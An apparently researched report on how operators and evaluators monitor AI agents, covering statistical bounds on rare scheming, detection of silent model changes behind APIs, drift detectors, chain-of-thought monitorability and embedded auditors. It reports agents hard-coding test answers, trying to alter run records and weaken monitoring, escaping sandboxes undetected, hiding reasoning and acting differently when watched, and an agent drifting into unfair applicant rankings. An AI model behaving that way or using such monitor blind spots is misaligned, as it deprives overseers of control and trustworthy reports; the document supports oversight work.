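The absence of top-level alerts is good evidence that conspicuous scheming was very rare in the sessions the monitor read. If it read 20 million sessions and would have caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3 in 20 million, or about one in 7 million. If it would have caught only one case in 100, the bound would rise to about one in 67,000. The absence of alerts puts no bound on the rate of behaviour that the monitor can't recognise.

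The correction for judge error can't help here, because when the observed rate is zero, the corrected estimate is never above zero, however poor the judge's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues show that such a zero can be misleading. Their ordering agent's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of generated tests, but human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge had written notes about possible bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use them. OpenAI's alerts go to people, so the same failure is less likely there, but OpenAI's observed rate of zero also depends on how the monitor assigns severity.

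OpenAI has some evidence that its monitor is sensitive. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. But employees mostly report what they can see, so the reported incidents were probably among the easier ones to detect. The monitor also caught every case in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several ways. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in everyday work.

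The figures also did not cover everything OpenAI's agents did. Out of 20 million sessions, the unmonitored 0.1% could include up to 20,000. Most of the unmonitored sessions were in custom or local setups, where agents may behave differently. The agents in the Hugging Face incident four months later were working in evaluations, where OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running.

Even a random audit of 10,000 unflagged records would hardly reduce uncertainty about such rare behaviour. OpenAI says it needs more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which staff stage misbehaviour to see whether the monitor catches it. These tests can measure the monitor's sensitivity with far fewer records, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that testers think to stage.

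## How to tell a real shift in behaviour from noise

The count of any behaviour varies from week to week by chance alone. An operator who suspects a real shift needs to find out whether the model behind the agent has changed and, separately, whether the agent now chooses different approaches to the same work.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Three updates in the spring of 2026 made Claude Code worse without changing the models. A provider can also move a model to new hardware without any customer noticing a difference.

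### Has the model behind the service changed?

Many companies build agents on a model they rent through an API. They can't see its weights, so they have to trust the provider to keep serving the same model under the same name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model behind an API. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It doesn't matter much that the prompt is unrelated to the changes they are looking for, because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt.

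The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, for instance, and other customers' requests slightly affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore use a statistical test:

1. They collect the same number of answers from two periods.
2. Within each period, they average each token's log probability.
3. For each token, they take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test score.
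4. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the score again. They repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that score higher than or equal to the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first week, and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.30 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.19. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits of the data score 0.19 or more, then p = 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This comparison with random splits is called a permutation test. It doesn't assume that the fluctuations follow a particular distribution, because it uses the data to estimate how much the score varies when the periods make no difference.

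To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The mildest alterations included a single step of fine-tuning. They compared their test with two others, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one:

| Test | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
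| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (compares longer answers) | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate. But it costs less than 1/2,000 as much, so an operator can afford to run it every hour.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for over four months. They reported a change only if an endpoint's score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also high in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the published weights.

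No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of those the researchers contacted, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. The results vary between providers, and some of the samples are small. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, but by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, their true rate could be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

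The method's main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% did. Providers can also unintentionally hinder the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made each check more expensive.

A detected change may not matter. At one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens. The test also misses some important changes. A provider could make answers shorter by adjusting when the model stops, without changing the first token. Changes to the scaffold go undetected too. If someone had run the test on Anthropic's API in the spring of 2026, it would have shown no change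 while Claude Code's users were complaining.

### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the third test in the table in *Model Equality Testing*. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other better than they match answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting changes such as compression or a hidden watermark. When applied to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 as different from the published weights. An operator can run the test on prompts from its own work, so an alarm is more likely to concern something its customers will see.

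Newer methods get more information from less text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. The temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, so the model should always choose the likelier word. But when two words are nearly tied, small fluctuations decide between them, and the answer varies between requests. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

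Finding these prompts is simple. The researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Later checks send five of them three times each. If both words are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all agree a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will show such agreement in only about one check in 1,000:

(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.001

On the altered open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at that price. It found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

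Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Each check sends 800 short requests and converts the answers to embeddings, as Clio does with its descriptions of conversations. For each prompt, the score is

2 × (average distance between the periods) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

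This is close to zero if answers from different periods are no further apart than answers from the same period.

Frequent checking produces more false alarms. An operator who tests every hour and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time will run 8,760 tests a year and get about 440 false alarms. Leshin and colleagues use e-values to combine the evidence from successive checks. E-values are a statistical tool designed so that repeated checks do not increase the risk of a false alarm.

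Researchers tested a monitor on five deliberate changes, including a different model and a compressed version of the same one. Four set off an alarm at the next check. The fifth, a small reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. In real use, an alarm in December 2025 led the provider Parasail to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm at nearly every check of one model in November, while the model's own developer, Moonshot, set off none. DeepInfra's customers may have seen worse answers or no difference that affected their work, and they would have had to look at what their agents did to find out.

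### Has the agent changed its approach?

An agent's strategy share is the fraction of comparable tasks in which it takes a given approach. Tasks are comparable if they are of the same kind and about equally difficult, and the agent has the same tools and permissions for them. Suppose a coding agent often has to repair software that fails a test, and a model judge sorts its sessions by approach:

| Approach | March | September |
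|---|---|---|
| Corrects the code | 80% | 76% |
| Rewrites the test | 10% | 10% |
| Asks the user | 6% | 8% |
| Hard-codes the answer the test expects | 4% | 6% |

The last approach is a shortcut that makes the test pass without fixing the fault. To measure how far the whole pattern has moved, an operator can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are an approach's shares in the two periods and m is their average, the divergence is

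½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where each sum runs over all the approaches. It is zero if the shares are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two periods have no approach in common. For the table, it is about 0.0020.

Whether a divergence of 0.0020 is large depends on the number of sessions. Even if behaviour hasn't changed, two samples of n sessions each, sorted into k approaches, will have an average divergence of about (k − 1)/(4n). With 500 sessions from each month, that average is 0.0015, and chance alone would produce 0.0020 or more about 27% of the time. With 5,000 sessions from each month, the average is 0.00015, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for 0.0020.

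Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a monitor called RiskGate that uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure compares the new shares directly with the old ones instead of with an average. It becomes infinite if the agent does something it never did in the first period, so they start every count slightly above zero.

Neither measure shows whether the change is for the better. If March and September swapped places in the table, the agent would be taking fewer shortcuts, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be the same. The operator also has to look at which shares rose and which fell.

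### Detecting a rise in one shortcut

If the operator already knows which behaviour to worry about, it can watch that behaviour session by session instead of comparing whole months. It can do this with the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement to their test.

Suppose the shortcut's normal share is 4% and the operator wants to know if it rises to 6%. The running sum starts at zero. After each session, the operator adds

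- ln(0.06/0.04) ≈ +0.405 if the agent took the shortcut
- ln(0.94/0.96) ≈ −0.021 if it did not

If the sum would fall below zero, the operator sets it back to zero. If it reaches 5, the operator investigates.

Each addition measures how much better a 6% share explains that session than a 4% share does. While the true share is 4%, the sum loses about 0.004 per session on average and keeps returning to zero. Once the share rises to 6%, the sum gains

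0.06 × 0.405 − 0.94 × 0.021 ≈ 0.0045

per session, so it takes roughly 5/0.0045, or 1,100 sessions, to reach the threshold. (The average is somewhat lower, at about 900, because the sum can't lose ground below zero.) Without that floor, months of good behaviour would push the sum far into the negative, and a later rise would have to cancel all of it before the operator heard anything.

A lower threshold detects the rise sooner but causes more false alarms:

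| Threshold | Rough delay after a rise to 6% | Average gap between false alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 660 sessions | 5,000 sessions |
| 5 | 1,100 sessions | 40,000 sessions |
| 7 | 1,500 sessions | 300,000 sessions |

Raising the threshold increases the detection delay proportionally and the time between false alarms exponentially. A product with 1,000 comparable sessions a day and a threshold of 5 would detect the rise in about a day and have a false alarm roughly every 40 days. At the same threshold, a product with 100 sessions a week would take 11 weeks to detect the rise and go almost eight years between false alarms. Its operator might reasonably choose a threshold of 3, especially if the shortcut can destroy customers' data.

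Larger changes take far fewer sessions to detect. If the share jumped to 12%, the sum would reach 5 in about 170 sessions, compared with roughly 3,000 if it rose to 5%.

The detector can also raise false alarms if the operator misjudges the normal share. If the share had been 5% all along and the operator had estimated it at 4%, the detector would raise an alarm about every 3,000 sessions although nothing had changed. An estimate of 4% from 1,000 sessions has a 95% interval of about 3% to 5%, so this mistake is quite possible. With 10,000 sessions, the interval narrows to about 3.6% to 4.4%.

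These calculations treat sessions as independent, but one customer may send 50 similar tasks in a row. Marín and Chaudhary suggest replacing the number of sessions n with a smaller effective number,

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between successive results. If ρ is 0.2, 1,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 667 independent ones.

Real rates also vary for reasons that no formula includes, as OpenAI found when it tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT while each model was in use. An operator should therefore run the detector on records from earlier months in which nobody found a fault. If the detector raises many more alarms than the table predicts, the threshold is too low for that product.

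### Ruling out other causes

A persistent rise from 4% to 6% shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the agent. The operator can first reweight the later sessions to match the original mix of tasks and check whether the rise remains. The CUSUM also needs correcting for the task mix. The operator can set a separate normal rate of the behaviour for each type of task and, after each session, add the amount that corresponds to that session's type.

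Reweighting can't help with a type of task that didn't exist in the first period, or when the tasks within a type have become harder. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks avoids both problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a site called MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 coding tasks from a fixed benchmark every day. The site runs the actual product, so it can detect changes to the scaffold that a test of the API would miss.

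With only 50 runs a day, however, the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points in a day to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 runs) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 runs). Anthropic eventually found a drop of about three points after it limited the length of Claude Code's answers. A drop of three points would not be significant after a week of such results, and would only just be significant after a month. Fixed tasks also become less representative as users bring new work, and an agent may recognise them as tests.

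An operator can test for a real shift on current, real tasks by running a comparison agent. This is a frozen copy of the live agent, including its model, instructions and memory, that receives a small random share of the incoming work. If the shortcut becomes more common in both agents, the likely cause is the tasks, the tools or the judge. If it becomes more common only in the live agent, the live agent has changed. The comparison needs many sessions to be useful, because with 1,000 sessions per agent, a difference between 4% and 6% is barely distinguishable from chance.

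If the operator rents the model, the provider might change it for both agents at once, and the operator would wrongly blame the tasks. The operator can use log-probability tracking or one of the text-only tests to check that the comparison agent is unchanged. When the provider retires an old model, the operator has to freeze a new copy, preferably while the old one is still running, to measure the difference between them.

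The judge has to stay the same too, because a new version may make different mistakes. If the judge has to be replaced, the operator can have the new one relabel a stored sample of old sessions. If the old judge found the shortcut in 4% of March's sessions and the new one finds it in 6% of the same sessions, the apparent rise comes from the judge. A judge that runs on a rented model can change without notice, so the operator should repeat this check from time to time even if it hasn't changed anything.

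A log of updates helps find the cause of a real change in behaviour. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends matching unusual behaviour against changes to the configuration and model. AWS also advises recording who made each configuration change. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes calculating a hash of the system prompt, a short code that changes if the text does, and comparing it with the approved hash every time the agent runs. For the agents described here, the log should also cover tool versions, memory settings and the judge.

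The last session at which the CUSUM was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the rise began. If the sum rose above zero on 17 April and the log shows a new system prompt on 16 April, the prompt is the likely cause. But Anthropic released a new model and a new instruction for Claude Code on the same day, and a log can't separate the effects of two such updates. Giving each update to a random half of users first would separate them.

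Finally, an operator who watches many measures will see some of them move by chance. With 20 independent measures and a 5% risk of error for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of measures. Marín and Chaudhary, for example, watch two streams of data and want a total risk of 1%, so they allow 0.5% for each.

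The same issue affects the CUSUM. Twenty detectors with a threshold of 5 would together raise a false alarm about every 2,000 sessions, compared with every 40,000 for a single detector. Raising each threshold by ln 20, or about 3, restores the 40,000-session gap, but the delay in detecting a rise to 6% grows from 1,100 sessions to nearly 1,800. Each extra measure therefore slows the detection of changes in the measures operators care about most.

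### Baselines that update themselves

Every comparison needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at release will eventually make every day look abnormal, because users and agents change for legitimate reasons. AWS recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

A rolling baseline reduces false alarms but can hide slow drift. Suppose the share of sessions that use the shortcut rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, and the operator compares each week's 1,000 sessions with the previous week's. Chance alone often moves the difference by more than a point, so the operator can't detect a rise of 0.2 points. After a year, the share has gone from 4% to 14.4% without any weekly comparison revealing the change. A comparison with the original baseline would have shown a rise of two points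 after ten weeks and four after twenty.

The live version of log-probability tracking similarly compares each day's answers with the previous day's. This suits its purpose because providers usually replace a model all at once, but it would be a poor way to watch an agent whose memory grows by a few notes a day. Leshin and colleagues keep the same baseline until their monitor detects a change, then replace it, so slow drift can build up and eventually set off an alarm. After several resets, however, the baseline may be far from the behaviour that the developer originally tested.

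An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping two baselines. A rolling baseline detects sudden faults, and a fixed one shows how far behaviour has moved from the version that passed testing. The operator should replace the fixed baseline only after someone has read a sample of sessions and decided that the new behaviour is acceptable. The old baseline is still worth keeping, because changes that are each acceptable can add up to one that nobody would have approved.

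### Proposed detectors of agent drift

Several recent papers propose complete systems for detecting drift in agents. They contain some useful ideas, but their evidence comes from simulations, synthetic data or worked examples.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index. Three concern tool use, and the others cover the consistency of answers, coordination between agents, and signs of trouble such as new kinds of error. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An index of 1 means perfect stability, and the system reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

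Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems but only 50.6% in drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions about how agents decline, so they are not evidence that a real agent will drift after 73 interactions. Marín and Chaudhary cite these figures under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", although they also mention that Rath simulated the workflows. Their paper reports no measured detection rates for RiskGate.

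The design of the index also raises doubts. A shortcut that the agent takes in 4% of interactions has a 44% chance of not appearing in the first 20 (0.96^20), so the baseline would often miss it. Averaging 12 measures can also hide a serious change in a few of them. For example, tool use has a weight of 0.25, so if all three of its measures fell to zero while the rest stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the system would not report drift.

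*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. A trading agent will use different tools when it switches from research to executing orders, so comparing it only with its earlier behaviour on the same goal avoids mistaking the switch for drift. Within each goal, the system measures changes in the pattern of actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But its alarm thresholds adapt to past variation, so gradual drift could raise the threshold meant to catch it.

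Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so the test may have been much tidier than real work. One of the two existing systems compared with MI9 detected 94%, which suggests that most of the violations were easy to find. The 99.81% is for all six parts of MI9 together, including its checks on permissions and on the order of actions, so it doesn't show how well the drift detector works alone. Wang and colleagues say their results need validation in live use.

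Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the chain of thought, because an agent can keep making the same decisions for different reasons. They convert each record of reasoning to an embedding and compare the average direction of the latest 100 embeddings with that of an approved baseline. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 records, and people must check at least 10% of them. If the provider changes the model, the operator suspends the agent and builds a new baseline.

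Their most useful result is a warning about sample sizes. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 baseline records in half and see how far apart the halves are. But random variation in the distance between two averages depends on the size of both samples:

- for two halves of the baseline, 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- for the baseline and the latest records, 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The real comparison is therefore 50% noisier than the one used to set the threshold. In the simulation, this mismatch caused false alarms for about 90% of the unchanged high-risk agents. Setting the threshold with random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline records solves the problem. The same precaution applies to any detector that compares a large baseline with a small recent sample.

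With the corrected threshold, the method flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But the test used random vectors in place of embeddings from a language model, and the researchers moved the drifted ones so far that their scores were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. Real drift may be much smaller. Even if the embeddings of reasoning in shortcut sessions were at right angles to those from all other sessions, which would make them very easy to tell apart, a rise in the shortcut's share from 4% to 6% would move the average by a distance of only about 0.0002. The thresholds for the riskiest agents in the simulation were around 0.02. The method might detect a change throughout an agent's reasoning, but it would almost certainly miss a 50% increase in a rare shortcut.

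A convincing test of these detectors would use real agents. Researchers could leave some copies of an agent unchanged and raise a strategy share by a known amount in others, for instance by planting notes in their memory. They could then measure how long each detector took to flag the change and how often it raised a false alarm on the unchanged copies. Leshin and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the model behind an endpoint, but the four papers on agent drift report no such experiment. Such a test would need many sessions. By the 3/n rule, showing that false alarms occur less than once in 40,000 sessions takes about 120,000 sessions of an unchanged agent without an alarm.

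## Whether monitoring can be relied on, and who can check it

An operator can only detect drift in behaviour that its monitor recognises. Suppose a monitor catches 85% of an agent's unauthorised actions and raises 10 correct alerts a month, which means the agent takes about 12 such actions a month. If the monitor later catches only 55% and still raises 10 correct alerts, the agent is taking about 18, so unauthorised actions have risen by about half with no change in the number of alerts.

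AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### What AISI measured in December 2026

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can see only the planning that a model writes down. AISI, which tests leading models before release, therefore measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best of the models tested earlier reached only about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving maths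 problems isn't the same as planning sabotage. But a monitor can learn less from a model's written reasoning if the model can work out more without writing.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows how well models can do this when explicitly instructed, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

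In a further experiment, AISI tested monitors that were given an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure was 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, and below 15% for earlier models.

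The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. As a share of all runs, undetected escapes come to

0.36 × 45% ≈ 16%

An earlier model that never refused and escaped undetected 14% of the time would have almost the same overall rate. The experiment therefore suggests that monitors are more likely to miss an escape attempt when a recent model makes it. It is weaker evidence that recent models escape more often. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so neither percentage is an estimate for a released product.

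The monitor remained most effective against escapes that required the most complex actions, catching nearly all of them. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. A company that tells its agents they are monitored may therefore have less evidence to review.

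According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in how well Astra can be monitored. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own run records and weaken monitoring. In those cases their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. This is encouraging, but companies are most likely to find the cases in which an agent's reasoning reveals what it is doing.

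### How the forecast of May 2026 has fared

AISI had predicted much of this seven months earlier in *Loss of Oversight*, the report based on interviews with 25 experts. It identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken. According to Taylor, its lead author, the chain of thought was the most informative signal available to monitors and was already under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone would provide a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are plainly incriminating, but would not be enough.

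The sandbox results fit that description well, and Taylor and colleagues found some properties weakening faster than they had anticipated. It is too early to score the forecast properly. For example, it used "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance that a problem would become as severe as the report suggested before AI fully automates AI research, which hasn't happened yet. AISI made both the forecast and the measurements, so the developers' reports are useful as separate evidence.

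Today's agents mostly store memories as text, so a reviewer who wants to know why Copilot changed its habits can read its notes. One concern in the forecast is that future agents might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or update their weights between sessions. An operator could still test such an agent with an empty memory, but could no longer look up the note responsible for a change.

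In a personal comment on the May report, Taylor described oversight at the time as "Not great, not terrible". People could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, but faults that a model wasn't aware of were much harder to find.

The report recommends that developers keep their most informative monitoring signals out of training. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Developers should also state which properties their safety arguments depend on, and keep measuring them. For example, an argument that relied on a model being unable to plan without writing out its reasoning might have been reasonable when it was made but wrong months later.

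### How far better monitors can compensate

Monitors improve too, as Sheahan's comparison of three OpenAI judges showed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent detected more when it was given more computation to reason for longer. Access to the agent's chain of thought improved detection further and increased the benefit of additional computation.

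The same research describes two other ways to improve detection. A developer can ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its answers. The developer can also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

But extra computation can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects the two abilities that AISI measured, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning,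 which trains a model through rewards, and training on text written by other models could both make models better at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a better monitor gets more out of a given record, while newer agents may put less into it. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger in real use, and the answer probably differs between kinds of misbehaviour. A monitor can check a false claim that the tests passed against the log, however little reasoning the agent writes. But it may have little evidence besides the reasoning to show whether an agent deliberately did poor work on a research task.

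Using several monitors helps only if they miss different things. If two monitors each miss 30% of cases and their misses are independent, together they miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

Two monitors that each miss 30% of cases will still miss 30% together if they miss the same ones. Monitors built on the same model and reading the same reasoning may come close to this. Taylor lists the study of such shared failures among the research he would most like to see.

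### What each party can see

Even a good monitor sees only the records that its owner holds. When a company runs an agent on a rented model, the information is spread over several organisations:

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the model's reasoning | What happens after the answer leaves its servers |
| Company running the agent | Session records, stored notes and tool results | The model's full reasoning and unannounced changes to the model |
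| User | The agent's answers and finished work | Most of the steps that led to them |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company agreed to show | Later versions and anything outside the agreement |
| Regulator | Documents and incident reports from companies | Faults that no company has recognised |

Suppose a recruitment company runs an agent that ranks job applicants and keeps notes on whom employers chose to interview. Over six months, the agent learns from its notes to prefer steady employment, and begins to rank people lower if they took time off for illness or to care for a relative.

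The model provider sees thousands of ordinary requests to rank CVs. The recruitment company sees the notes, but each one is accurate, and a preference for steady employment doesn't look like a fault. The employer, which is the user here, sees a shortlist of well-qualified people. It also holds confidential forms on which applicants gave reasons for career breaks, but it never sees how the agent ranked the people it left out. An auditor tested the agent in January, when its memory was empty. The regulator has received no report because nobody knows about the problem.

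Of 1,000 applicants, 200 had taken such a break, and 10 of them (5%) reached the shortlist, compared with 120 of the other 800 (15%). Anyone who combined the employer's forms with the recruitment company's rankings would notice the difference immediately. Neither organisation can calculate it alone, and privacy rules may give both good reasons not to share the data.

The problem is smaller within a company that develops its own agents, because the company holds most of the records. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which the company's staff review whatever its monitors flag. Outsiders then depend entirely on the company. Apollo Research notes that even access to the chain of thought is voluntary.

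### Apollo's proposal for evaluators inside a developer

Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason for embedded evaluation. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed six claims about detection for evaluators to test, including claims about the coverage, capability and trustworthiness of the developer's monitors. The capability claim concerns rogue internal deployment, in which agents operate inside the company but outside its control. Evaluators would also assess whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately. The proposal deliberately excludes sandboxes and other means of limiting damage.

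Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. An evaluator could test coverage by comparing the monitor's logs with a separate record of where models ran, such as bills for computing time. Any run that appears in that record but not in the logs went unmonitored, as the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident did.

Evaluators need staged misbehaviour to test whether a monitor can catch it, because real cases are too rare. If a monitor catches 60 out of 60 independent staged cases of one kind, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that kind at about 5%. Reaching the same bound for each of five kinds would require 300 cases, and any kind that nobody staged would remain untested.

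To test the trust claim, another developer's model could reread a sample of the same records. This comparison is worthwhile because when Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face records, its analysis often favoured the agent. Disclosure is the easiest claim to test if the evaluator can compare the company's internal list of incidents with what the company told customers, authorities and the public, and when.

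An incident reaches the public only if every stage works:

chance of publication = covered × detected × escalated × disclosed

Each term is the chance that a stage succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose 98% of incidents occur where a monitor is running, the monitor flags 80% of those, staff escalate 90% of the flagged cases, and the company discloses 90% of the escalated ones. Only about 64% of incidents would become public, even though each stage succeeds at least 80% of the time. An evaluator who checked only the monitor would find an 80% detection rate and might conclude that 80% of incidents become public.

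OpenAI is the first developer to try a version of this with Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question is the most relevant to whether monitoring works.

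### Independence, privacy and cost

The obvious objection is that evaluators who work inside a company depend on it. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors but says they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Apollo's access has agreed limits. If those limits exclude the systems where problems are most likely, a clean report could reassure people without good reason.

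Apollo's answer is "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers can then tell whether evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look. This makes a weak investigation easier to recognise but no stronger. A developer that dislikes the results can also decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

On privacy, GovAI argues that evaluators inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls, since they use the company's own systems. That addresses the risk of leaks better than the question of customers' consent. A customer who let a developer read a conversation to improve its product may not have expected a stranger to read it. Evaluators studying records of released agents could instead design an analysis and receive only summaries, as METR and two universities did in Anthropic's pilot with Clio. They would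 then have to trust the software that wrote the summaries.

Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work. A team of the same size working all year would need 72 person-months, for just one evaluator at one developer. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments begin with at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Few people have the skills for these assessments, and many of them already work for developers.

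If evaluators test claims about monitoring, the cost of checking should grow more slowly than the number of sessions. The 60 staged cases above give the same bound whether an agent handles a million sessions or a billion. But coverage can cost more to check at a larger company, because its agents run in more places. Smaller businesses that run customer-service agents are unlikely to host a team of evaluators, so an audit of a widely used monitoring product would probably help their customers more.

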